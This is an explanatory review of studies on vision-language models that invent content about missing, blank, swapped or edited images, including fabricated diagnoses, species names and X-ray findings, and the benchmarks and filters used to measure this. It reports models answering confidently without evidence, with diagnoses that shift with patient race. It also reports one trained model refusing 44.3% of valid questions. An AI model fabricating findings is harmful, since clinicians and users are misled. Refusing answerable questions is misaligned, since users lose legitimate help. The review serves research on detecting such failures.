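In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues built Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and satellite views. They gave models the questions without any images. GPT-5 judged the responses, counting one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

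The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify a bird, Gemini-3-Pro named a red-shouldered hawk, *Buteo lineatus*, and described the rusty barring on its chest. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The species and tissues are real and the details fit them, so checking the answers against a reference book would not reveal the errors.

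The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. That instruction implies that an image is present. Some of the questions imply more. For example, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" presupposes both an X-ray and a fracture. Phantom-0 therefore partly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the companies' consumer apps than through their APIs, but the difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

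A Carnegie Mellon University study found a much lower rate, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). Master's student Siddharth Vohra analysed about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to questions about missing chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images. The models declined to answer in 82% of cases and invented a diagnosis in 18%. Vohra counted invented diagnoses, while Phantom-0 counts confident answers of any kind. The two studies also used different questions and prompts, so both rates could be correct.

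Vohra's average also combines very different results from 12 simulated patient profiles. The invented diagnoses varied with age, sex and race. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a mole, Claude named melanoma in nearly every response. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, for about 77% of young Black patients who asked about a chest X-ray.

Invented diagnoses are also more often diseases than normal findings. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a final diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Because the prompt stated that one image was attached, the test imitates an upload that fails inside a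 larger program, and its results may not apply to a user who forgets to attach the picture.

### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Training lowers a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The researchers compare the best possible model that ignores images with the best that uses them. With A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image, the gap between their losses is

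H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the entropy of the answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the entropy once the image is known too. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information the image adds about the answer.

That difference is small when the question makes the answer predictable. Suppose 95% of the training questions about pneumothorax have the answer "no", and the film always determines the answer. The answer's entropy without the film is about 0.29 bits, so using the film perfectly lowers the loss by only 0.29 bits per answer. If half the answers were "yes", it would lower the loss by 1 bit.

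Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training penalises a confident answer about one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question:

P(a | q, ∅) = ∫ P(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q, according to the training data. The equation would explain the lean towards disease, because people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy. However, the researchers assume that models behave this way and do not prove it.

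Their experiments give stronger evidence that training data plays a role. They tested ten open models with three kinds of unsuitable image: a black image, a real image from the same field that did not show what the question asked about, and an image from an unrelated field. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45–88% of cases. When the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on additional ordinary examples, its rate rose from 45% to 96%.

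Training the models to decline when the image was black or wrong lowered the mirage rate for every model, to between 3% and 18%. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on images from an unrelated field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
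| Refusals on valid images | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The hardest case, in which one patient's X-ray is attached to another patient's record, is also a realistic hospital error. The share of valid questions refused also varied widely. In one training run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions.

Most of the reduction in the mirage rate came from including wrong images in the training data. Training on unanswerable questions about valid images, without any wrong images, left Qwen's mirage rate at 77%. Among untrained Qwen models, the rate fell with size but remained substantial, from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. All these rates are probably too high, because human annotators rejected about 40% of the mirages that the judge model flagged in an audited sample.

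### High scores without the picture

Benchmarks would expose mirages if they usually led to wrong answers, but often they don't. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Each of the four models tested averaged 70–80% across six benchmarks. Scores by benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%.

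Random guessing accounts for part of this score. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, and a random choice among five would be right 20% of the time. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers the ratio to 57%. Guessing raises the score more on VQA-RAD, where Asadi and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even if the questions contained no clues.

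Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but their results for Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks contradict this. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of medical exam questions, also exceeded its accuracy without images.

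Physicians can also answer many of these questions from text. *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* compared physicians with two older models on written cases that came with images:

| | Text only | Text and image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 40% | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 85% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 67% | 90% |

By the same ratio, physicians would have a mirage score of about 51%, even though they do look at the images. Physicians gained much more from the images than the models did, but the models scored higher without them and so had less room to improve.

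How much a model's score falls without the image depends partly on whether the model still answers. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 Italian medical exam questions that explicitly required an image and replaced each image with a blank one.

| Model | Correct image | Blank image | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
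| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large fall in accuracy as the strongest evidence of visual grounding, but they also report that it fell largely because GPT-4o refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o reads real images better than the other models do. The other models' small falls show that they could answer most of these questions from the text, even though the researchers had chosen the questions for needing a picture. The models' explanations often described invented findings, such as features of a heart tracing that the blank image did not contain.

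In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion parameters and no image encoder and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This finding is more about the benchmark than about radiology. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions in the same style, so it could learn which wordings tend to go with which answers. The radiologists had no such practice. The larger models may have read the films and still scored lower than the small model because it had learned the test's wording. The result proves that ReXVQA's questions and options contain enough clues for a high score, so a high score on it is poor evidence of skill with X-rays.

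Benchmark developers often look for such clues by telling a model to guess without the image. Asadi and colleagues compared that method with leaving the image out and not telling the model to guess. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and equally well in two. Developers who rely on telling models to guess will therefore miss some questions that a model can answer from text.

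The researchers suggest that the two prompts put the model in different modes, and that it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it proceeds as if the image were there. That is possible, but the prompts differed in more than one way. The guessing prompt told the model that the image was missing and also asked it to write down its reason. Testing one instruction at a time would show which one lowers the score.

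### Filtering out the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model first answers the benchmark's questions without images. The researchers then delete every question that any model answered correctly, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, the filter removed about three-quarters of each benchmark.

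| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5 → 15.4% | 63.5 → 22.1% | 68.8 → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5 → 41.1% | 65.9 → 39.1% | 77.8 → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0 → 67.1% | 68.0 → 68.2% | 81.0 → 72.8% |

The filter deletes questions that models answered correctly by luck, along with questions that contain clues. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Many of the deleted questions may therefore have needed the image.

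The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because every model answered them incorrectly without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. It may have repeated many of its wrong choices from the test without the image, and some of the official answers may be wrong. The score does not estimate how well GPT-5.1 interprets microscope images in general.

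Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are relative, since adding a fourth model would change which questions are kept and therefore the scores. They also emphasise that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on both, but the new gaps of 2.0 points on 514 questions and 1.1 points on 428 are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.1's original 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro disappeared, which is a clearer change.

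Some fields need no such filter. Ahmed and colleagues compared accuracy with and without images in ten fields, from chest X-rays to documents. Including the image raised accuracy by 1.2 points in one field and by 77.3 points in another.

### Swapping and covering the image

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this by swapping films between patients. They asked a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film shows pneumonia, then repeated the ones it answered correctly with another patient's film. The answer should change if the new film had the opposite label for pneumonia and otherwise stay the same.

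An ideal model would change none of its correct answers after a same-label swap and all of them after an opposite-label swap, a difference of 100 percentage points. A model that ignores the image would have a difference of zero, even if it guesses well. The table gives the results for the five vision-language models.

| Model | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label | Difference, in points |
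|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

(The difference for Gemma is slightly smaller than the two columns imply because it covers only the questions that the model answered after both swaps.)

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, and Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. The other three models used the film, but they kept about half of their initially correct answers when the film changed and the opposite answer became correct.

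Removing the image can understate how much a model uses it. Qwen kept 64.3% of its correct answers without any film, but the opposite-label swap changed nearly twice as many of its answers as the same-label swap, so the content of the film did affect its answers.

Accuracy without the image can also be a misleading measure of how much a model relies on the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the films with random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer that Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen gave to a question about a finding was "no". Their accuracy therefore depended only on how many of those questions had "no" as the correct answer. The models would have seemed independent of the image on a benchmark of mostly normal films, and heavily dependent on it if most films were abnormal.

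When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped films, they matched the replacements only on the finding in question, so a replacement could also differ from the original in tubes, patient position or other diseases. A changed answer therefore proves that the model used something in the film, but not that it used the signs of pneumonia.

Covering part of the film gives a more specific test. For 452 questions, the researchers blacked out the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the relevant finding. This changed 17.5–33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the film. Blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position, changed 9.6–15.3%. The marked area therefore mattered, but most correct answers did not change when it was covered.

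An answer that stays the same when the box is blacked out is not necessarily a fabrication. When two radiologists read 100 of the abnormal films this way, one changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct and the other changed 13.3%. Both could use evidence outside the box, and one judged that only half the boxes covered the main location of the finding.

The models' confidence did not reveal which answers depended on the marked area. Qwen's confidence averaged 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the box was covered and 93.5% for those that did not. Gemma and MedGemma were also slightly more confident in the answers that stayed the same.

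### Testing one phrase at a time

In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a visually irrelevant hallucination as a clinical statement, such as one in a chest X-ray report, that the image could confirm or refute but does not support. Despite the name, the definition includes statements that the image contradicts. It excludes omissions and statements that the image alone cannot settle, such as a claim that a physician was telephoned.

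CLEAR splits a report into phrases and uses another model to find the image region for each phrase. It blurs that region, has the original model write a new report, and checks whether the phrase still appears. It also measures how well the phrase matches the image before and after the blur. A small statistical model combines these signals into a risk score. If "left pleural effusion" still appears after CLEAR blurs the lower left lung, the phrase probably did not come from that part of the image.

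CLEAR gave a hallucinated phrase a higher risk than a supported one 79.8% of the time on reports that MedGemma wrote for MIMIC-CXR films. Chance would give 50%, and the best earlier method reached 76.6%. Two language models labelled each phrase by comparing it with the radiologist's report, and Zou and colleagues kept only the labels on which both models agreed, which may have removed the hardest cases. On a smaller set of 200 phrases that two clinicians had reviewed, CLEAR reached 80.1% for reports and 82.1% for answers to questions.

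Normal findings are particularly difficult to check this way. A true, well-supported "No pneumothorax" can remain in the report after the image is blurred, because a blurred lung shows no pneumothorax either. Negative or normal phrases made up 79.6% of the supported phrases that CLEAR wrongly flagged and 87.4% of the hallucinations it missed. These phrases are common in radiology reports, so the shares alone do not prove that CLEAR handles them worse than others. The study measures how well CLEAR detects visually irrelevant hallucinations and does not estimate how often models produce them.

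Editing a part out of an image avoids the ambiguity of blurring, because the correct answer is known to be that the part is not visible. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on 452 general images, each with an essential part removed. The models answered 94.2–99.8% of the questions about the original images correctly. On the edited images, they reported the part as not visible only 39.6–70.1% of the time (46.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 54.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5). No model gave the correct answer for 73 of the edited images.

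These models were given clear pictures and still reported parts that were missing, much as a model in *TerraIncognita* described a proboscis that was not visible in a photograph of a moth. The images are not specialist ones, so the rates may not apply to insects or X-rays. A biological version could remove the antennae from photographs of beetles and ask models what shape the antennae are.

### Misleading words and misleading images

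Researchers can also keep the image unchanged and alter the accompanying text. Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, found that misleading text made models interpret medical images less accurately.

A question that assumes an absent object is present can lead a model to accept that it is there. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on everyday photographs. Qwen2-VL-7B recognised 92.5% of the objects that were present and correctly denied 97.9% of unrelated absent ones. It correctly denied 86.8% of absent objects that would have suited the scene, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. When the question assumed that such an object was present, for example by asking what logo was on the cap, the model rejected the false premise only 59.3% of the time. In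 radiology, asking "How large is the effusion?" about a normal film carries the same risk.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, on pictures that conflict with ordinary expectations. In one part of the test, each model gave the expected answer instead of the pictured one on only two to four items, too few for the planned analysis. The scoring also dropped any reply that matched neither answer, which excluded more than a quarter of the replies given without an image.

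A second image can also mislead a model. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), Banerjee, Lee and colleagues paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two synthetic photographs of the same invented patient's skin, face or hands. One photograph showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox for an X-ray that fits chickenpox pneumonia. The other showed a harmless or unrelated look-alike, such as acne. The researchers asked three leading models to describe only what was visible in the photograph, with and without the X-ray. The table shows how often the models reported a clinically significant abnormality that was not in the photograph.

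| Model | Look-alike alone | Look-alike with X-ray | True sign alone | True sign with X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

The added findings tended to fit the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra described pale-yellow nail polish correctly when it had only the photograph. When given the same photograph with an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it described the nails as thickened, discoloured and excessively curved, which are signs of yellow nail syndrome. Claude Fable 5.1 reported vesicles on a patient with acne only when the X-ray suggested chickenpox.

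When the two images belonged together, the X-ray also helped the models miss fewer true signs. The omission rate of Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 27.5% to 12.5%. A doctor would similarly examine a rash more closely after seeing a suspicious X-ray. But a doctor asked to describe only the rash should not report blisters that aren't there, and a colleague who took that description as independent support for the diagnosis would count the X-ray twice.

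Each rate is based on only 40 photographs, so the uncertainty is wide. The increase on look-alikes was statistically significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not for Gemini 4 Argon. Clinicians approved the images, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the descriptions. The researchers chose look-alikes that would be easy to confuse with the real signs, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary practice.

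The study did not pair the look-alikes with normal X-rays. If errors rose as much beside a normal X-ray, the cause would be the presence of a second medical image, not the disease it suggests. The invented findings in the examples closely match the suggested disease, which is evidence that the disease matters, but only a comparison with normal X-rays would show how much of the increase the disease explains.

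## Tests against expert answers: species names and medical findings

Blurring or swapping an image can show whether a model uses it, but not how often the model's answers are correct. To measure accuracy, researchers question models about images that experts have already identified or reported on, and compare the answers with the experts'. Published error rates range from under 6% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error.

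### Small models and camera-trap animals

Many camera traps have no reliable internet connection, so a model that names the animals on site has to run on a small computer. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared small versions of Qwen3-VL (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 billion) with BioCLIP, which has only 0.3 billion. The images came from camera traps and from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers share clear photographs of wildlife. The table shows how often each model picked the right species from the list of 96.

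| Model | Clear photographs | Camera-trap images |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 89.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% |

(BioCLIP's camera-trap figure covers only images cropped to the animal. The best vision-language model scored 32.0% on those.)

A random pick would be right about 1% of the time, so even Gemma3 has learned something about the animals. BioCLIP leads the weaker models partly because it always returns a species from the list. Qwen3-VL 2B gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the camera-trap questions, and Zhou and colleagues counted those as wrong. The 8B model seldom failed to answer, so the 33-point gap between it and BioCLIP on clear photographs is the fairest comparison. The researchers also compressed the vision-language models' weights, as a field computer would require, but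 not BioCLIP's.

BioCLIP's accuracy fell 18.0 points on camera-trap images, and Qwen3-VL 8B's fell 22.3. Accuracy fell for genus and family as well as species, which suggests that the images were hard to read. Blur and darkness can hide the features that identify a family as well as those that distinguish its species.

Many errors were near misses, so accuracy rose from 37–44% at the species level to 77–80% at the order level. The models identified the mule deer, *Odocoileus hemionus*, only 3.1% of the time because they confused it with another deer of the same genus. The aardvark has no close look-alike, yet the models identified it only 17.1% of the time, and their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals.

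### How many of the names exist

When the vision-language models had to name the animals without the list, between 5.9% and 9.6% of their responses had the form of a species name but matched no species in the GBIF database. That range appears to cover the study's two samples of images, because the breakdown for one sample adds up to 9.6%:

| Type of answer | Share of 1,949 responses |
|---|---|
| Real species, but not the one pictured | 90.0% |
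| Real genus with an invented epithet | 6.3% |
| Invented genus | 3.3% |

The paper does not make clear which responses these percentages cover. The three types account for almost all of the 1,949 responses, with no row for correct answers, so either all 1,949 are wrong answers or the "real species" row includes correct identifications. Invented names make up about a tenth of the errors in the first case, and 12% in the second if a fifth of the responses are correct. In both cases, a model that misnames an animal usually gives the name of another real animal, and checking that name against a database would not detect the error.

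The rate of invented names varied more between models than between the two samples. Gemma3 invented names three to eight times as often as any version of Qwen3-VL, and larger versions of Qwen3-VL invented fewer than smaller ones. The ranking was the same in both samples, but Zhou and colleagues drew both from the same pool of images, so the ranking might not hold at a new site.

### From phylum to species

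Rayeed and colleagues tested 18 open models, with about 4 to 38 billion parameters, on a benchmark called Bio-VQA. Its taxonomic part has 100,000 images, 10,000 from each of ten groups of organisms, with separate questions for each rank. The last column of the table shows the score for giving the most common answer to every question without looking at the image.

| Rank | Average of 18 models | BioCLIP-2 | Most common answer |
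|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Class | 54.5% | 87.4% | 10.0% |
| Order | 54.1% | 82.1% | 11.1% |
| Family | 38.2% | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 69.1% | 3.5% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% | 54.4% | 0.1% |

Half the images show chordates, which makes the phylum score less impressive. Three models did worse than they would have by answering "Chordata" every time. The best model gave the correct scientific name for 26.9% of the images. The remaining answers cannot all be counted as invented names, because the score does not distinguish a closely related species from a name that doesn't exist.

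Rayeed and colleagues conclude that larger models improve mostly at coarse ranks. Between the versions of InternVL3 with 8 and 38 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 18.7 percentage points on class but only 6.5 on scientific name. In relative terms, however, scientific names improved more. Their accuracy rose by about half, though only from 12.4% to 18.9%, while accuracy on class rose by just over a third.

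When asked for an organism's common name, the models were right 3.9% of the time without options and 64.5% of the time with four. But guessing among four options would score 25%, and the wrong options were random members of the same class. The alternatives to a butterfly could be a beetle, a wasp and a fly, so a model could choose correctly without knowing the species. Many organisms also have several common names, which probably lowered the score without options. Without options, the same models gave the correct scientific name three times as often as the correct common name. These effects weaken Rayeed and colleagues' claim that the difference proves the models have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it.

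Bio-VQA also includes a clear case of fabricated measurement. Rayeed and colleagues asked for the length or width of a beetle's wing cases in photographs that included a scale bar. Giving the same length and the same width for every beetle would come within 20% of the true value 41.0% of the time, and 15 of the 18 models did worse. Their answers used the right units but varied too little, as if the models were giving a typical size instead of measuring each beetle.

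### Credit for a near miss

Under exact matching, calling a cougar a lynx is as bad as calling it a mushroom. The hierarchical precision and recall that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues propose would separate the two answers. Rayeed and colleagues use a related score, Wu–Palmer similarity:

similarity = 2s / (a + t)

Here a is the number of steps in the answer's path through the classification, t is the number in the true path, and s is the number they share. Hierarchical precision is s/a and recall is s/t. Their harmonic mean is also 2s/(a + t), so the two methods give the same combined score for a single answer. The table applies both methods to the cougar's seven-step path.

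| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Puma* with an invented epithet, scored as *Puma* | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| *Puma* with an invented epithet, scored as a wrong species | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Felidae | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| *Lynx lynx* | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chordata | 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The invented species scores higher than the correct answer "Felidae". A name that doesn't exist isn't in the classification, so the scoring program has to assign it a position. If the program uses the genus, the fabrication receives perfect precision. Partial credit helps measure how close a model came, but it needs a separate count of invented names.

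Scores based on wording are no substitute for a classification. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues took 100,000 pairs of labels from a classification of 10,000 species and measured how well several text-similarity scores agreed with hierarchical precision, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Exact matching reached 0.01 and measures of word overlap reached 0.18. The best result, 0.35, came from using CLIP to compare the label with a photograph. Word overlap works poorly partly because unrelated species can share a word in their names, as the animal *Puma concolor* and the tree *Abies concolor* do.

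### Chest X-rays against radiologists' reports

Wang and Li built the HalluCXR benchmark from 856 chest X-rays of 220 patients in MIMIC-CXR. According to the CheXpert labels, 153 of the X-rays were normal and the rest had one or more findings. Wang and Li prompted six models to do three tasks with each X-ray: describe all findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the image. This produced 15,408 outputs.

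A program searched each output for 12 findings, allowed for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the result with the labels. An output counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one fabricated finding or omitted at least one real one. Wang and Li checked the method against 250 human annotations.

| Model | All outputs | Normal films | Description | Yes or no | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
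| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |

The overall range of 61.9–82.3% includes omissions as well as fabrications. Wang and Li counted 22,560 fabrications and 13,542 omissions, or about 1.5 and 0.9 per output. BiomedCLIP, the only contrastive model, had the lowest rate. Some of the counted errors may be correct observations that the radiologist left out of the report, such as the pacemaker in an example from *TransXplainRRG* (2026).

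The differential prompt raises the totals further because it asks for possible diseases, most of which the patient will not have. A program that looks for findings outside the labels will therefore flag nearly every answer. Without that prompt, GPT-5.1's overall rate would fall from 71.1% to about 58%.

Wang and Li also report that hallucinations on normal films were the most likely to be severe. The judge model graded 51.9% of these as severe, compared with 27.4–43.8% on the other groups of films. This is partly because a normal film has no confirmed finding to omit, so the errors are mainly fabrications, and the grading scheme gives a pneumothorax invented on a normal film as an example of a severe error. When measured by the share of outputs with at least one severe error, however, normal films were the worst group only for Gemini 3 Flash, and three of the other models did worst on films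 with a single finding.

The models tended to report common findings too often and miss rare ones. They fabricated lung opacity most often (29.6%), followed by pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. Wang and Li attribute this to how often each finding occurs in the training data. That fits the pattern but isn't the only explanation. "Lung opacity" is a broad term that suits many films, while fractures and pneumothoraces can be faint. The sample also contained only 18 films with fractures and 21 with pneumothoraces.

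*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence of missed pneumothoraces. It includes 432 films that show one, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B did not report a pneumothorax in any of them. On one film, HuatuoGPT described well-expanded lungs with no air outside them, while MedGemma and Lingshu correctly reported the collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT's false denial was as detailed as a fabricated finding, and a score averaged over many diagnoses would hide such errors.

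### Question format, length and stated confidence

Switching from descriptions to yes-or-no questions lowered the hallucination rate by 55 points on average across the five models that write text. Wang and Li recommend such questions as the cheapest first defence. Their own results give a reason for caution, because "yes" was the correct answer to 79% of the questions. A model that always said "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time, almost exactly the rate of the two models that did best. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions, removes this advantage:

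| Model | Error rate as reported | Error rate if "yes" and "no" counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 47.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 45.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT did no better than chance, and Gemini 3 Flash did only slightly better. GPT-5.1 moved from fourth place to first. Qwen2-VL mostly answered "no" and looked far worse than the others only because "no" was seldom correct. In a clinic where most films are normal, the reported error rates could reverse.

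Hallucinated outputs were also longer, averaging 1,297 characters against 402 for clean ones. In a random pair with one output of each kind, the hallucinated one is longer 78% of the time. However, differential diagnoses are both long and nearly always marked wrong, so length partly reflects which prompt the model received. Among descriptions alone, the figure falls to 65%, and among yes-or-no answers to 45%, slightly worse than chance. A length threshold might help pick out reports for review, but cutting long reports short could replace fabrications with omissions.

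Wang and Li also prompted every model to give its confidence. Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of 100% in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained a hallucination. Gemini 3 Flash was much better calibrated, with an average gap of 11 points between stated confidence and accuracy, compared with 73 points for Qwen2-VL. Stated confidence is therefore useless for some models and moderately informative for others, and a user can't tell which without a test like this one.

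### What a vote of six models gains and loses

Combining models that make different mistakes can remove some of their errors. Wang and Li combined their six models by vote, reporting a finding only if enough of them mentioned it. They also tried giving more weight to better-calibrated models, or to models with a good record on that finding. In the table, the fabrication rate is the share of absent findings that the combined report includes, and the omission rate is the share of present findings that it leaves out.

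| Rule for reporting a finding | Fabrication rate | Omission rate | Reported findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model mentions it | 32.9% | 12.4% | 29.3% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| At least five | 0.0% | 80.8% | 100% |
| Weighted by calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% | 50.1% |
| Weighted by record on each finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 59.9% |

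The paper's headline result, an 84.8% reduction in fabrication, compares the last row with the first. The first row is a weak baseline because it includes the fabrications of all six models, so it must be at least as bad as any one of them. The improvement over a single good model would be smaller.

For every 100 findings that are really present, the rule in the first row reports 88, along with about 211 false ones. The rule in the last row reports 48, along with about 32 false ones, so it misses more than half of the real findings, and two in five of the findings it reports are wrong. Weighting by calibration misses about a third, which would suit a screening programme better, but it reports one false finding for every true one.

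### How much depends on the films and the scoring

All the HalluCXR films came from one institution. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compares two models, CheXagent and MedGemma, on films from three institutions. CheXagent's false-alarm rate for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was 55.6 percentage points higher on the MIMIC-CXR collection than on OpenI. On a third collection, PadChest, MedGemma reported no findings as present in 21,862 judgments, so it fabricated none but missed every finding that was present. The cause may be technical, such as the format of the image files, but a hospital that relied on results from elsewhere would not have expected this failure.

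The scoring rule matters just as much. *RadMatch* (2026) includes a template report with the same text for every patient. On a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, the template averaged 0.38 errors per report, and none of the ten models did significantly better. On CT scans, GREEN, a metric for machine-written reports, ranked the template first on three of four collections. A metric that compares disease labels ranked the template last wherever the researchers computed it.

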